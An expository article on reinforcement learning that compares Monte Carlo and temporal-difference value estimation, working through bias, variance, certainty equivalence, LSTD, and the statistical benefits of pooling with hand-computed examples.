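# Bootstrapped and Monte Carlo value estimates: what each learns from limited data, and when bootstrapping inherits systematic error

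## What is being estimated, and how do Monte Carlo and bootstrapping go about it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with actions whose consequences appear over time. A program repeatedly acts and receives a numerical score, and the scores add up. Much of the field depends on the narrower task of predicting how much score the program will accumulate from its present situation until the end. A chess program, for example, must make this prediction to judge a position before the game is over.

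A learner can get these forecasts from experience in two basic ways. With the Monte Carlo method, it waits for the outcome and averages the outcomes that followed similar situations. With bootstrapping, whose standard form is temporal-difference (TD) learning, it adjusts each forecast toward the one it makes a moment later.

### Returns and values

The chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* in Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook introduces the subject with the example of a drive home. A commuter leaves the office at 6:00 and guesses that she will be home in 30 minutes. At 6:05 she reaches her car, sees rain, and expects to need another 35 minutes. The highway goes well, and when she exits at 6:20 she expects another 15. Then she gets stuck behind a slow truck she can't pass. At 6:30 she expects another 10 minutes. At 6:40 she turns onto her own street and expects another 3,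 and she gets home at 6:43.

The technical vocabulary fits onto this directly. The *state* $S_t$ is the learner's description of the situation at step $t$, such as "at the car, raining". The *reward* $R_{t+1}$ is the number that arrives with the move to the next state, here the minutes that one leg of the trip took. ("Reward" is an odd word for minutes in traffic, but for pure prediction it makes no difference whether the number is welcome.) An *episode* is one complete drive. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a way of choosing actions in each state, possibly with some randomness; here it is the commuter's usual route and driving habits, which stay fixed. The *return* is the total reward from step $t$ to the end of the episode at step $T$:

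$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T$$

The *discount* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. The drive has no discount, so $\gamma = 1$ and the return from any point is just the time left. The *value* of a state is the expected return from it under the policy:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

This is the thing both methods estimate. Capital $V(s)$ will stand for the learner's current estimate of it.

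A state has the *Markov property* if, once the learner knows it, the past adds nothing to the prediction of the future:

$$P(S_{t+1}, R_{t+1} \mid S_t) = P(S_{t+1}, R_{t+1} \mid S_t, R_t, S_{t-1}, \dots, R_1, S_0)$$

It is better to read this as a requirement on the description than as a claim about the world. The description "on the secondary road" fails the requirement if knowing whether there was a truck a minute ago helps to predict the next ten minutes. Adding "behind a truck" may well be enough to meet it.

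The Markov property matters here because of a small piece of algebra. Every return is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state, $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$. If the next state contains everything relevant, the expected return from there on is $v_\pi(S_{t+1})$, regardless of how the learner arrived, and so

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{t+1} + \gamma v_\pi(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s]$$

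Monte Carlo needs only the definition of value. Bootstrapping relies on this second equation, and therefore on the step that used the Markov property.

### The two update rules

The Monte Carlo estimate is an average. If the learner has visited state $s$ on $N$ occasions and the returns that followed were $G^{(1)}, \dots, G^{(N)}$, then

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G^{(i)}$$

The learner need not store all those returns. It can adjust the estimate after each episode:

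$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[G_t - V(S_t)]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, the fraction of the gap that one update closes. Setting $\alpha = 1/N$ at the $N$th visit reproduces the plain average, while a constant $\alpha$ gives recent episodes more weight. Either way, the learner has to wait until the episode ends to make the update, because $G_t$ can't be computed before then.

TD(0), the simplest bootstrapping rule, replaces the return with the next reward plus the estimated value of the next state:

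$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)]$$

The quantity in brackets is the *TD error*, $\delta_t$, which is available one step after the prediction. *Temporal-Difference Learning* points out that the TD(0) target is an estimate both because it uses one sampled step instead of the expectation in the equation for value, and because it uses the current guess $V$ instead of the true $v_\pi$. A Monte Carlo target is an estimate only because it is sampled.

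Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines bootstrapping as moving an estimate toward a target that partly depends on that same estimate. TD learning does not involve the unrelated statistical method also called bootstrapping, which draws repeated samples from a data set, with replacement, to gauge the uncertainty of a result.

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, traced bootstrapping to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which used the difference between its evaluations of two successive positions to modify the earlier evaluation. Sutton separated the prediction method from the larger systems that used it and proved the first convergence theorem for it.

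### One drive, worked by hand

The table shows both rules applied to the Friday drive. Each error is the difference between the target and the commuter's prediction at the time.

| State | Minutes elapsed | Predicted minutes to go | Actual minutes to go | Monte Carlo error | TD(0) target | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office | 0 | 30 | 43 | +13 | 5 + 35 = 40 | +10 |
| At the car, raining | 5 | 35 | 38 | +3 | 15 + 15 = 30 | −5 |
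| Exiting the highway | 20 | 15 | 23 | +8 | 10 + 10 = 20 | +5 |
| Secondary road, behind truck | 30 | 10 | 13 | +3 | 10 + 3 = 13 | +3 |
| Entering home street | 40 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 |

With a step size of one half, Monte Carlo changes no estimates until 6:43, when it updates four at once: the office from 30 to 36.5, the car from 35 to 36.5, the highway exit from 15 to 19, and the secondary road from 10 to 11.5. TD(0) raises the office estimate from 30 to 35 as soon as the commuter reaches the car. It then lowers the car estimate from 35 to 32.5 at 6:20, raises the highway exit estimate from 15 to 17.5 at 6:30, and raises the secondary road estimate from 10 to 11.5 at 6:40.

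The two rules move the car estimate in opposite directions. TD(0) lowers it because the drive from the car to the highway exit was faster than expected. Monte Carlo raises it because a truck caused a delay later in the trip. If trucks are common on that road, the car estimate should reflect them, and TD(0) will carry that information back over several drives, through the estimate at the highway exit. If this truck was a fluke, Monte Carlo has included its full delay in the target for every earlier state.

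The two sets of errors are closely related. From any row, the TD errors down to the end of the drive add up to the Monte Carlo error: for the office, 10 − 5 + 5 + 3 + 0 = 13. In general, as long as $V$ does not change during the episode,

$$G_t - V(S_t) = \delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} + \gamma^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1}\delta_{T-1}$$

So a Monte Carlo update charges each state with every later surprise, and a TD(0) update charges it with the next one only.

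Two variations on the commute show why it can help to learn from an estimate before the real outcome is known. In the first, the commuter has again predicted 30 minutes, but after 25 minutes she is still in a traffic jam on the highway and expects another 25. A TD learner can immediately shift the original estimate toward 50. In the second, her firm moves to a new building, but she still enters the highway at the same place, and years of driving have given her good estimates from there onward. TD(0) has to learn only the new first leg and can combine it with the old estimates, whereas Monte Carlo has to learn the estimate for the new building from scratch, using outcomes that include the noise of the whole trip. Even when both methods replay the same fixed set of episodes until their estimates stop changing, they can settle on different answers.

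### Targets in between

Nothing forces a learner to choose between one step and the whole episode. An *n-step target* uses $n$ observed rewards and then a prediction:

$$G_{t:t+n} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}R_{t+n} + \gamma^n V(S_{t+n})$$

For the office estimate on that Friday, the targets for $n$ = 1 to 5 are 40, 35, 40, 43 and 43 minutes. The first four are the commuter's successive forecasts of her total travel time, and the fifth is the actual total.

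The *lambda-return* is a weighted average of all these targets, with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Each target gets $\lambda$ times the weight of the one before it, and the full return takes whatever weight is left over. With $K$ steps still to go in the episode, Murphy's definition comes to

$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\left[G_{t:t+1} + \lambda\,G_{t:t+2} + \dots + \lambda^{K-2}\,G_{t:t+K-1}\right] + \lambda^{K-1}\,G_t$$

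The weights sum to one. With $\lambda = 0$, only the first term remains, which is the TD(0) target. With $\lambda = 1$, the factor $1-\lambda$ is zero, so the bracketed terms drop out and leave $G_t$, the Monte Carlo target. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the office targets get weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625, and their weighted average is 39.125 minutes.

An equivalent form is often easier to think with:

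$$G_t^{\lambda} = R_{t+1} + \gamma\,[(1-\lambda)V(S_{t+1}) + \lambda G_{t+1}^{\lambda}]$$

At each step the learner combines its own prediction, weighted by $1-\lambda$, with what it later observes, weighted by $\lambda$. Subtracting $V(S_t)$ and unrolling the recursion gives $\delta_t + \gamma\lambda\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$, which is the earlier sum of TD errors with each successive error multiplied by another factor of $\lambda$. In the office example, this sum is 10 − 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.375 + 0 = 9.125, and adding $V(S_t) = 30$ gives 39.125 again. The choice of $\lambda$ depends on how reliable the learner's predictions are.

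### Bias and variance

Comparing the methods requires a measure of error. Imagine collecting many data sets of the same size and computing an estimate $\hat v$ of the true value $v$ from each. The *bias* is how far off the estimates are on average, $\mathbb{E}[\hat v] - v$. The *variance* is how much they scatter around their own average, $\mathbb{E}[(\hat v - \mathbb{E}[\hat v])^2]$. The *mean squared error* combines the two:

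$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat v - v)^2] = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A return has no bias as a target, since the value is by definition its expectation. It does have a lot of variance, because (as Murphy notes) it is a sum of many random rewards along a random path. The TD(0) target contains one random reward and one random next state, so it usually scatters less. But if the predictions at the next states are off, the target has a bias, which under the Markov property equals

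$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(S_{t+1}) - v_\pi(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s]$$

This is *inherited error*: error in one prediction that passes into another because the learner used it as a training target.

Suppose a trip has five legs whose times vary independently, each with a variance of 4 min². Suppose also that the prediction of the remaining time at the end of the first leg is always the same, and is one minute above the true expected value. After 10 trips, the Monte Carlo estimate, which averages the full returns, has variance 20/10 = 2 and no bias, so its mean squared error is 2. The bootstrapped estimate, which averages the one-step targets, has variance 4/10 = 0.4 and squared bias 1, so its mean squared error is lower, at 1.4. After 100 trips, both variances are ten times smaller but the bias is unchanged, so the errors are 0.2 for Monte Carlo and 1.04 for bootstrapping.

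### Two ways for a bootstrapped estimate to be wrong

That example held the faulty prediction fixed, but a real learner would keep training it too. Whether the bias then disappears depends on what caused it.

The error in a bootstrapped estimate may come from predictions that have not settled yet. In Sutton's example, a token moves through squares D, E and F and then off the right-hand end, which gives an outcome of 1. All three predictions start at 0.5. After one pass with a step size of one half, Monte Carlo has moved all three to 0.75, while TD(0) has moved only F, because the predictions at D and E matched the ones that came next. If the same sequence is repeated, E moves to 0.625 on the second pass, and D does not change until the third. Until then, D and E are wrong only because the outcome has not yet affected their predictions, and more training corrects this. Sutton's theorem covers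 Markov chains in which every episode eventually ends. It shows that with a small enough step size and a separate adjustable number for each state (his condition is somewhat more general), TD(0)'s predictions converge in expected value to the true values from any starting point.

The bias may also come from misspecification, in which case more training does not remove it. One form of misspecification is *aliasing*, where situations with different futures look identical to the learner. Sutton illustrates it with a board game. Experience has shown that a certain "bad" position leads to a loss 90% of the time. A player reaches a position she has never seen, moves from there into the bad one, and happens to win. Monte Carlo rates the new position a certain win from that one game. TD(0) moves its rating toward the bad position's 10% chance of winning, which is the better estimate if the bad position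 is equally bad however the player reaches it.

Suppose instead that the bad position always leads to victory when the player reaches it from the new one. This route accounts for a tenth of all visits to the bad position, and every other visit ends in defeat. The bad position's rating of 10% is then correct as an average, but the new position's true chance of winning is 100%. TD(0) still trains the new position toward 10%, however many games are played. Monte Carlo, which did worse in the original example, estimates it correctly. TD(0) could do the same if the state recorded which position came before.

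The other form of misspecification is *approximation error*, where the state contains everything relevant but the learner's class of functions cannot represent the true values. A commuter who uses one figure for minutes per mile will be wrong on the highway or the side streets, however carefully she fits it. Monte Carlo has this error too, because it fits the same formula. With bootstrapping, the error on the side streets also enters the training target for the highway.

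## Why do the two methods disagree about the same data?

Even when the learner's description of the world has no aliasing or approximation error, Monte Carlo and TD(0) can give different answers because data is limited. Sutton and Barto's textbook shows this with eight episodes and two states, A and B. One episode starts in A, moves to B with a reward of 0, and then ends with another reward of 0. The other seven start in B and end after a single reward, which is 1 in six of them and 0 in the seventh. The task is to estimate V(A) and V(B) without discounting.

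### Two answers for A

The two methods agree on B. The learner visited B eight times, and each time the episode ended at the next step, so the return was that one reward. Six of the eight returns were 1, so the Monte Carlo estimate is 6/8 = 3/4. TD(0) also gives 3/4, because the prediction after the end of an episode is always 0, which makes its eight targets equal to the eight returns.

Monte Carlo has only one return from A to average, 0 + 0 = 0, so it estimates V(A) = 0. TD(0) has only one transition from A, which went to B with a reward of 0. Its target for A is therefore 0 + V(B), and V(A) stops changing only when it equals V(B), which is 3/4.

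TD(0) reaches 3/4 through repeated passes over the data. The comparison assumes *batch updating*, in which the learner computes the change for every step in the data, applies the sum of those changes, and then repeats the process with the new values. If both estimates start at 0 and the step size is 0.1, V(B) goes to 0.6, 0.72 and 0.744 over the first three passes. V(A) goes to 0, 0.06 and 0.126, because each pass moves it a tenth of the way to the previous value of V(B). Both converge to 0.75. Sutton proved that with a small enough step size, the final predictions do not depend on the initial ones.

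The two methods differ in how much of the data they use to estimate the value of A. Monte Carlo uses only the one episode that passed through A. TD(0) uses that episode to learn that A leads to B, and all eight episodes to estimate what happens after B, including seven that did not visit A. The failure that followed A therefore gets one eighth of the weight in V(B).

Using the lambda-return as the target can also give intermediate answers. The batch estimate for A is then a weighted average of V(B), with weight $1-\lambda$, and the observed return of 0, with weight $\lambda$. This equals $\tfrac{3}{4}(1-\lambda)$, so $\lambda = 0.5$ gives 3/8. The same eight episodes can yield any estimate from 0 to 3/4, depending on how much weight the target gives V(B).

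### What each answer is best at

Batch Monte Carlo estimates each state's value by averaging its observed returns. Because the average of a set of numbers minimizes the total squared distance to them, these estimates always fit the observed returns best. In the example, V(B) = 3/4 differs from six returns by 1/4 and from two by 3/4, for a total squared error of 1.5. Monte Carlo's V(A) = 0 adds no error, while the bootstrapped estimate V(A) = 3/4 adds 0.5625, raising the total to 2.0625.

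The TD(0) answer is optimal in another sense, because it is the exact value under the *maximum-likelihood* model, the one that makes the observed data most probable. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its chance of heads is 7/10. Similarly, in a Markov process, the estimated chance of moving from one state to another is the fraction of departures from the first state that went to the second. In the model fitted to the eight episodes, A always goes to B with a reward of 0, and B ends with a reward of 1 three times in four, so the exact value of A is 3/4.

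Batch TD(0) always converges to the exact values of this fitted model. These values are called the *certainty-equivalence estimate* because the calculation treats the fitted probabilities as if they were known with certainty. This can be a strong assumption. Here, the model assigns probability 1 to the transition from A to B based on a single observed transition.

If the process is Markov and B's true value is 3/4, predicting 3/4 for A fits the old data worse than predicting 0 but predicts new data much better. A new return from A will be 1 three times in four, so predicting 3/4 has an expected squared error of 0.1875, all of it from randomness in the return. Predicting 0 has an expected squared error of 0.75.

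Sutton acknowledged that "optimal" can be defined in more than one way here. Given a prior distribution over possible Markov processes, Bayes's rule would yield the predictions with the smallest expected squared error, which may differ from the maximum-likelihood predictions. He chose maximum likelihood because it is very difficult to justify any particular prior. His theorem does not imply that batch TD(0) beats Monte Carlo on every data set, or that TD(0) learns faster when it sees each episode only once.

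### Where the fitted model comes from

TD(0)'s answer is the solution of a model, even though the method never stores a transition probability and textbooks therefore class it as *model-free*. This follows from the condition under which its updates stop.

Batch updating leaves $V(s)$ alone only if the TD errors from all the visits to $s$ add up to zero:

$$\sum_{t:\,S_t=s}\delta_t=0$$

The sum runs over every episode in the data, and each $\delta_t$ consists of a reward, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus $V(s)$. Let $N(s)$ be the number of visits to $s$, $N(s,s')$ the number of times $s'$ came directly after $s$, and $\bar r(s)$ the average reward on leaving $s$. Every visit that went on to the same $s'$ contributes the same $V(s')$, so the sum can be regrouped by destination:

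$$N(s)\,\bar r(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}N(s,s')\,V(s')-N(s)\,V(s)=0$$

Dividing by $N(s)$ gives

$$V(s)=\bar r(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\frac{N(s,s')}{N(s)}\,V(s')$$

This is the equation for value that relies on the Markov property, with observed frequencies in place of true probabilities. The fraction $N(s,s')/N(s)$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. Values that leave no net TD error at any state are therefore the exact values for the fitted model, and they are unique because every episode in the data ends.

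The blog post *Batch TD(0) as Dynamic Programming on the Empirical MRP* goes through this algebra in detail (an MRP, or Markov reward process, is a Markov process with rewards and no choice of actions). It adds that, because TD(0) uses the average reward, the equivalence needs a reward model whose maximum-likelihood fit has that average as its mean. This is true of a normal distribution but not of a Laplace distribution, whose maximum-likelihood centre is the median. For rewards of 0, 0 and 3, the fitted Laplace distribution would have a mean of 0, while TD(0) would use 1.

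The equations for all the states fit into one line. Let $\hat P$ be the matrix of fitted probabilities of moving between non-terminal states, and $\hat r$ the list of average rewards. Then

$$V=\hat r+\gamma\hat P V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V=(I-\gamma\hat P)^{-1}\,\hat r$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the example, with A listed before B and $\gamma = 1$,

$$\hat P=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \hat r=\begin{pmatrix}0\\3/4\end{pmatrix},\quad (I-\hat P)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad V=\begin{pmatrix}3/4\\3/4\end{pmatrix}$$

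Sutton proved the result for outcomes that arrive only at the end of an episode, without discounting. Pavse, Durugkar and colleagues (2020) formally proved the full version, with a reward at every step and a discount, in *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning*. The extension is straightforward, but to their knowledge nobody had published a proof before.

### Solving for the answer directly

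If the final answer is the solution of a set of linear equations, the learner can solve them directly instead of making repeated passes. This is *least-squares TD*, or LSTD, which Bradtke and Barto introduced in 1996. Boyan's *Technical Update* (2002) simplified the derivation and extended the method to every value of $\lambda$.

The algorithm describes each state by a list of numbers $\phi(s)$, its *features*, and predicts a weighted sum of them, $V(s)=\phi(s)^\top w$. For the one-step case it keeps a matrix $M$ and a vector $b$, both starting at zero, and after each transition it adds

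$$M\leftarrow M+\phi(S_t)\left[\phi(S_t)-\gamma\phi(S_{t+1})\right]^\top,\qquad b\leftarrow b+\phi(S_t)\,R_{t+1}$$

The features of a finished episode are all zero. When the learner wants predictions, it solves $Mw=b$.

A table of separate values is the special case in which each state has a feature of its own, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Then $M$ is just a record of counts. The visits to each state accumulate on the diagonal, the transitions between states enter with a minus sign (and the discount, if there is one), and $b$ holds the total reward collected on leaving each state. For the eight episodes,

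$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}V(A)\\V(B)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\6\end{pmatrix}$$

The second row gives V(B) = 6/8, and the first row then sets V(A) equal to it. With $\lambda = 1$, the −1 disappears and the first row reduces to V(A) = 0. Boyan interprets this as a model in which every state leads straight to the end of the episode, with the whole return as its reward. Monte Carlo therefore has an implicit model too, but one with no links between states. The single link from A to B accounts for the whole disagreement. When states share features, LSTD with $\lambda = 1$ is ordinary linear regression on the observed returns.

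The direct solution, LSTD, uses no step size or initial guess, and a poor choice of either can badly slow ordinary TD learning. Boyan compared the two approaches on a 13-state chain whose true values the features could represent exactly. LSTD reached a good approximation in fewer episodes at all six values of $\lambda$ he tried, against each of six step-size schedules for ordinary TD. But LSTD needs more computation. With $K$ features, it does on the order of $K^2$ operations per step and $K^3$ whenever it solves for the weights, while TD(0) needs only about $K$ per step. With a million features, $M$ alone would have a trillion entries, and repeated TD updates may be the only practical way to approach the same answer.

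### Better predictions from a worse fit

An example with one visit to A doesn't show how the methods compare on average. The usual test for that is a random walk over five states in a row, A to E. Every walk starts at C, the middle state, and moves one place left or right with equal probability until it leaves the row. Leaving on the right earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, so the value of a state is the chance of finishing on the right from there. From A to E, the true values are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6.

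Sutton and Barto ran batch versions of both methods on this walk. After each new episode, they trained each method to convergence on all the episodes so far and measured the root-mean-square error against the true values, averaged over the five states and 100 repetitions. Batch TD(0) was consistently more accurate than batch Monte Carlo over the 100 episodes they plotted.

Sutton had found the same pattern earlier with 100 training sets of ten walks each. He trained to convergence with seven settings of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. Accuracy improved rapidly as $\lambda$ fell from 1 and was best at 0. The Monte Carlo setting, $\lambda = 1$, was the least accurate, although it is the only one guaranteed to fit the training outcomes most closely.

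Two walks are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose one walk goes C, D, E and off the right end, and the other goes C, D, C, B, A and off the left end. The two methods then give these estimates.

| State | True value | Monte Carlo | Batch TD(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| E | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only at C and D. The learner left C three times and went on to finish on the right after one of those visits, so Monte Carlo gives 1/3. It left D twice, with one finish on each side, so Monte Carlo gives 1/2. Batch TD(0) uses the individual moves. C went to D twice and to B once, and V(B) = 0, so V(C) = ⅔V(D). D went once to E, whose value is 1, and once back to C, so V(D) = ½ + ½V(C). Solving these gives V(C) = 1/2 and V(D) = 3/4.

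Monte Carlo fits the returns from these walks better, with a total squared error of 1.17 against 1.375. Batch TD(0) is nevertheless closer to the truth at both states. When the second walk stepped from D back to C, its remaining luck had nothing more to do with D. Monte Carlo still holds the eventual finish on the left against D in full. TD(0) holds only the move back to C against it, and values C by everything that happened after C in either walk. (With other pairs of walks Monte Carlo can come out ahead, which is why the experiments average over many.)

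One measure of error compares the estimates with the observed returns, and the other compares them with the expected returns, which are the real target but do not appear in the training set. An observed return is the true value plus noise, so a method that fits a handful of returns as closely as possible also fits the noise. Batch TD(0) fits the returns less closely because it requires the value of each state to agree with the values of the states that follow it. The true values of this walk satisfy that constraint, so imposing it removes noise. The gain in accuracy depends on the process, and no general theorem guarantees that TD(0) is more accurate at every sample size.

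### Accidents that the fitted model keeps

Certainty equivalence also means that the final answer includes every accident in the observed frequencies. Some of those accidents are avoidable. A transition probability in the fitted model mixes two things, how often the policy chose each action and where each action led:

$$\hat P(s'\mid s)=\sum_a\hat\pi(a\mid s)\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$$

Here $\hat\pi(a\mid s)$ is the fraction of visits to $s$ on which the learner took action $a$. The environment's behaviour usually has to be estimated from data, but the policy is often a program whose action probabilities the learner can read directly. Pavse and colleagues pointed out that batch TD(0) uses the observed action frequencies even then. They call the resulting error *policy sampling error*, to distinguish it from errors in the estimated behaviour of the environment.

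Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. One always leads to a return of 1 and the other to a return of 0, so the state's true value is 1/2. In a batch of six visits, the policy happens to choose the good action four times. Batch TD(0) and Monte Carlo both estimate the value as 4/6, although anyone who knew the policy could see that the batch over-represents the good action.

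The correction weights each target by the action's true probability divided by its observed frequency:

$$\hat\rho=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The good action gets a weight of 0.5/(4/6) = 0.75 and the bad one 0.5/(2/6) = 1.5, so the estimate becomes (4 × 0.75 × 1 + 2 × 1.5 × 0)/6 = 1/2. This kind of reweighting, called *importance sampling*, is commonly used on data from a different policy. It is unusual to apply it to data from the policy being evaluated, where the ordinary weight is 1 for every action and changes nothing. Pavse and colleagues proved that with their weights, batch TD(0) converges to the value of the true policy in the fitted environment.

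In a deterministic 4 × 4 grid, where the action frequencies are the only source of sampling error, the corrected method was more accurate, and its advantage grew sharply with more data. By about ten episodes, the batch contained every possible move, and the correction removed the policy sampling error completely. In CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the improvement was statistically significant at every batch size but one. On a similar task with continuous actions, it was marginal for small batches and significant for larger ones. Very large batches need less correction because the observed action frequencies are closer to the true probabilities.

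The correction requires the learner to know the policy's probabilities, and it can't reweight an action that never occurred. One version of the algorithm in effect counts a missing action as worth 0. If the good action had come up on all six visits, that version would still give the right answer of 1/2, but only because the bad action really is worth 0. That version also diverged when an approximate value function replaced the table of values, so the experiments with function approximation used a version that weights the whole TD error. More fundamentally, reweighting actions corrects only one part of the fitted Markov model and doesn't check whether a Markov model was appropriate.

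### Two worlds behind the eight episodes

Suppose B is a sorting hub for parcels and A is a depot that sends its parcels through the hub. The reward is 1 if a parcel arrives on time and 0 if it is late. One parcel in eight comes from A.

If the hub loads all parcels onto the same vans, and three quarters of them arrive on time wherever they came from, the true value of A is 3/4. After eight parcels, the batch TD(0) estimate is 3/4, while the Monte Carlo estimate is 0 because the only parcel from A arrived late. After 8,000 parcels, about 1,000 of them from A, the Monte Carlo estimate will also be close to 3/4.

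In another possible world, the truck from A always reaches the hub after the last van has left. Every parcel from A is late, and six in seven of the others are on time. The on-time rate at the hub is again 7/8 × 6/7 = 3/4, so V(B) = 3/4 is still correct as an average over all parcels, but the true value of A is now 0. Monte Carlo estimates this correctly after one parcel from A. Batch TD(0) gives 3/4 after eight parcels and is still close to 3/4 after 8,000, because the hub's records don't include where a parcel came from. This is aliasing, as in the board game, and the same remedy would work, which here means giving parcels from A a separate state.

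We can't tell from the eight episodes which world produced them, because they include only one parcel from A, which was late. A parcel from A is always late if the truck misses the vans, but it is also late a quarter of the time if the vans take everything.

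## How much accuracy does bootstrapping gain when the Markov assumption holds?

When all parcels share the same vans, Monte Carlo estimates the value of depot A only from A's parcels, an eighth of the total, while batch TD(0) uses the parcels from every depot. One parcel's outcome has a variance of 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.1875, so after 8,000 parcels the mean squared error is about 0.1875/1,000 for Monte Carlo and an eighth of that, 0.1875/8,000, for TD(0).

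In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) worked out the corresponding factor for any finite Markov chain. They compared batch TD with *first-visit* Monte Carlo, which uses only the return that follows an episode's first visit to a state. Both methods keep a separate value for each state and learn from the same independent episodes.

### Counting the episodes that share a later state

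A return differs from its expected value because of luck along the way. If the learner knew the true values $v$, each TD error $R_{t+1}+v(S_{t+1})-v(S_t)$ would measure the luck of one step, and the errors would add up to the gap between the return and $v(s)$, as they did for the drive home. Under the Markov property these errors are uncorrelated, so their variances simply add. Let

$$\sigma^2(s')=\mathrm{Var}[R_{t+1}+v(S_{t+1})\mid S_t=s']$$

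be the variance that one departure from $s'$ contributes, and let $N(s')$ be the number of visits to $s'$ in an episode. Then $s'$ contributes $\mathbb{E}[N(s')\mid S_0=s]\,\sigma^2(s')$ to the variance of a return from $s$.

Either method has to average this luck away. Monte Carlo averages the luck at $s'$ only over visits that came after a visit to $s$, since no others enter the returns from $s$. TD averages it over every visit to $s'$, whatever came before. Cheikhi and Russo call the fraction of visits available to Monte Carlo the *coupling coefficient*:

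$$C(s,s')=\frac{\mathbb{E}[N(s\to s')]}{\mathbb{E}[N(s')]}$$

Here $N(s\to s')$ counts the visits to $s'$ from the moment the episode first reaches $s$. For the parcels, $C(A,B)=1/8$. Every state has a coupling of 1 with itself.

The *inverse trajectory pooling coefficient* is the average coupling over all the states that may follow $s$, with $s$ itself included:

$$C(s)=\sum_{s'}\mu_s(s')\,C(s,s'),\qquad \mu_s(s')=\frac{\mathbb{E}[N(s')\mid S_0=s]\,\sigma^2(s')}{\sum_u\mathbb{E}[N(u)\mid S_0=s]\,\sigma^2(u)}$$

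The weight $\mu_s(s')$ is the share of the variance in returns from $s$ that arises at $s'$. Cheikhi and Russo proved that as the number of episodes $n$ grows,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(\hat V_{TD}(s)-v(s))^2]}{\mathbb{E}[(\hat V_{MC}(s)-v(s))^2]}\;\longrightarrow\;C(s)$$

The coefficient $C(s)$ can't exceed 1, so with enough data TD is at least as accurate as Monte Carlo. A small value means that episodes from many different starting points pass through the same later states, which Cheikhi and Russo call pooling. Both errors shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so Monte Carlo needs $1/C(s)$ times as many episodes to match TD.

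### A web shop with 100 page designs

Cheikhi and Russo give the example of a shop that randomly shows each visitor one of 100 versions of a web page. Each visitor either leaves or clicks through to a checkout page, which is the same for everyone. A purchase there earns a reward of 1, so the value of a version is the chance that someone who sees it buys.

Suppose that each design gets 1,000 visitors, that 10% of them click through, and that 5% of those buy. The true value of every design is then 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Monte Carlo divides a design's sales by its visitors. It has about five sales per design to go on, and its variance is

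$$\frac{0.005\times0.995}{1{,}000}=4.975\times10^{-6}$$

The standard error is 0.0022, almost half of the value itself.

TD multiplies two estimates, the design's own click rate and the purchase rate at the checkout. Only 1,000 visitors inform the click rate, but about 10,000 people from all 100 designs inform the purchase rate. To a very close approximation, the variance of the product is

$$0.05^2\times\frac{0.1\times0.9}{1{,}000}+0.1^2\times\frac{0.05\times0.95}{10{,}000}=2.25\times10^{-7}+0.475\times10^{-7}=2.725\times10^{-7}$$

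The ratio of the two variances is 0.055. The standard error falls from 0.0022 to 0.0005, or from 45% of the true value to about 10%.

The pooling coefficient gives the same answer without any mention of sample size. Only two states contribute luck:

| State | Expected visits per episode from this design | One-step variance | Share of the return's variance | Coupling with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
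| The design itself | 1 | 0.05² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.000225 | 4.5% | 1 |
| Checkout | 0.1 | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 | 95.5% | 1/100 |

So $C(s)$ = 0.045 × 1 + 0.955 × 0.01 = 0.055. Monte Carlo would need about 18,000 visitors per design to be as accurate as TD is with 1,000.

The split also shows what limits the gain. With 1,000 designs instead of 100, the coefficient would fall only to 0.046, because visitors to other designs provide no information about this design's click rate. Where the randomness occurs also matters as much as the amount of sharing. If only 0.5% of visitors clicked but everyone at the checkout bought, each design would still be worth 0.005 and all 100 would still share the checkout. But the checkout outcome would be certain, so $C(s)$ would be 1 and TD would gain nothing.

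All of this assumes that a buyer at the checkout is equally likely to complete the purchase whichever design she came from.

### Chains that meet early and chains that meet late

The theorem is about the limit of many episodes, so Cheikhi and Russo checked it by simulation. Their *layered chain* has several layers of five states each. An episode visits one state per layer and ends after the last layer. The transition probabilities are chosen at random, and the rewards are noisy. They gave both methods 2,000 episodes and repeated the experiment 10,000 times.

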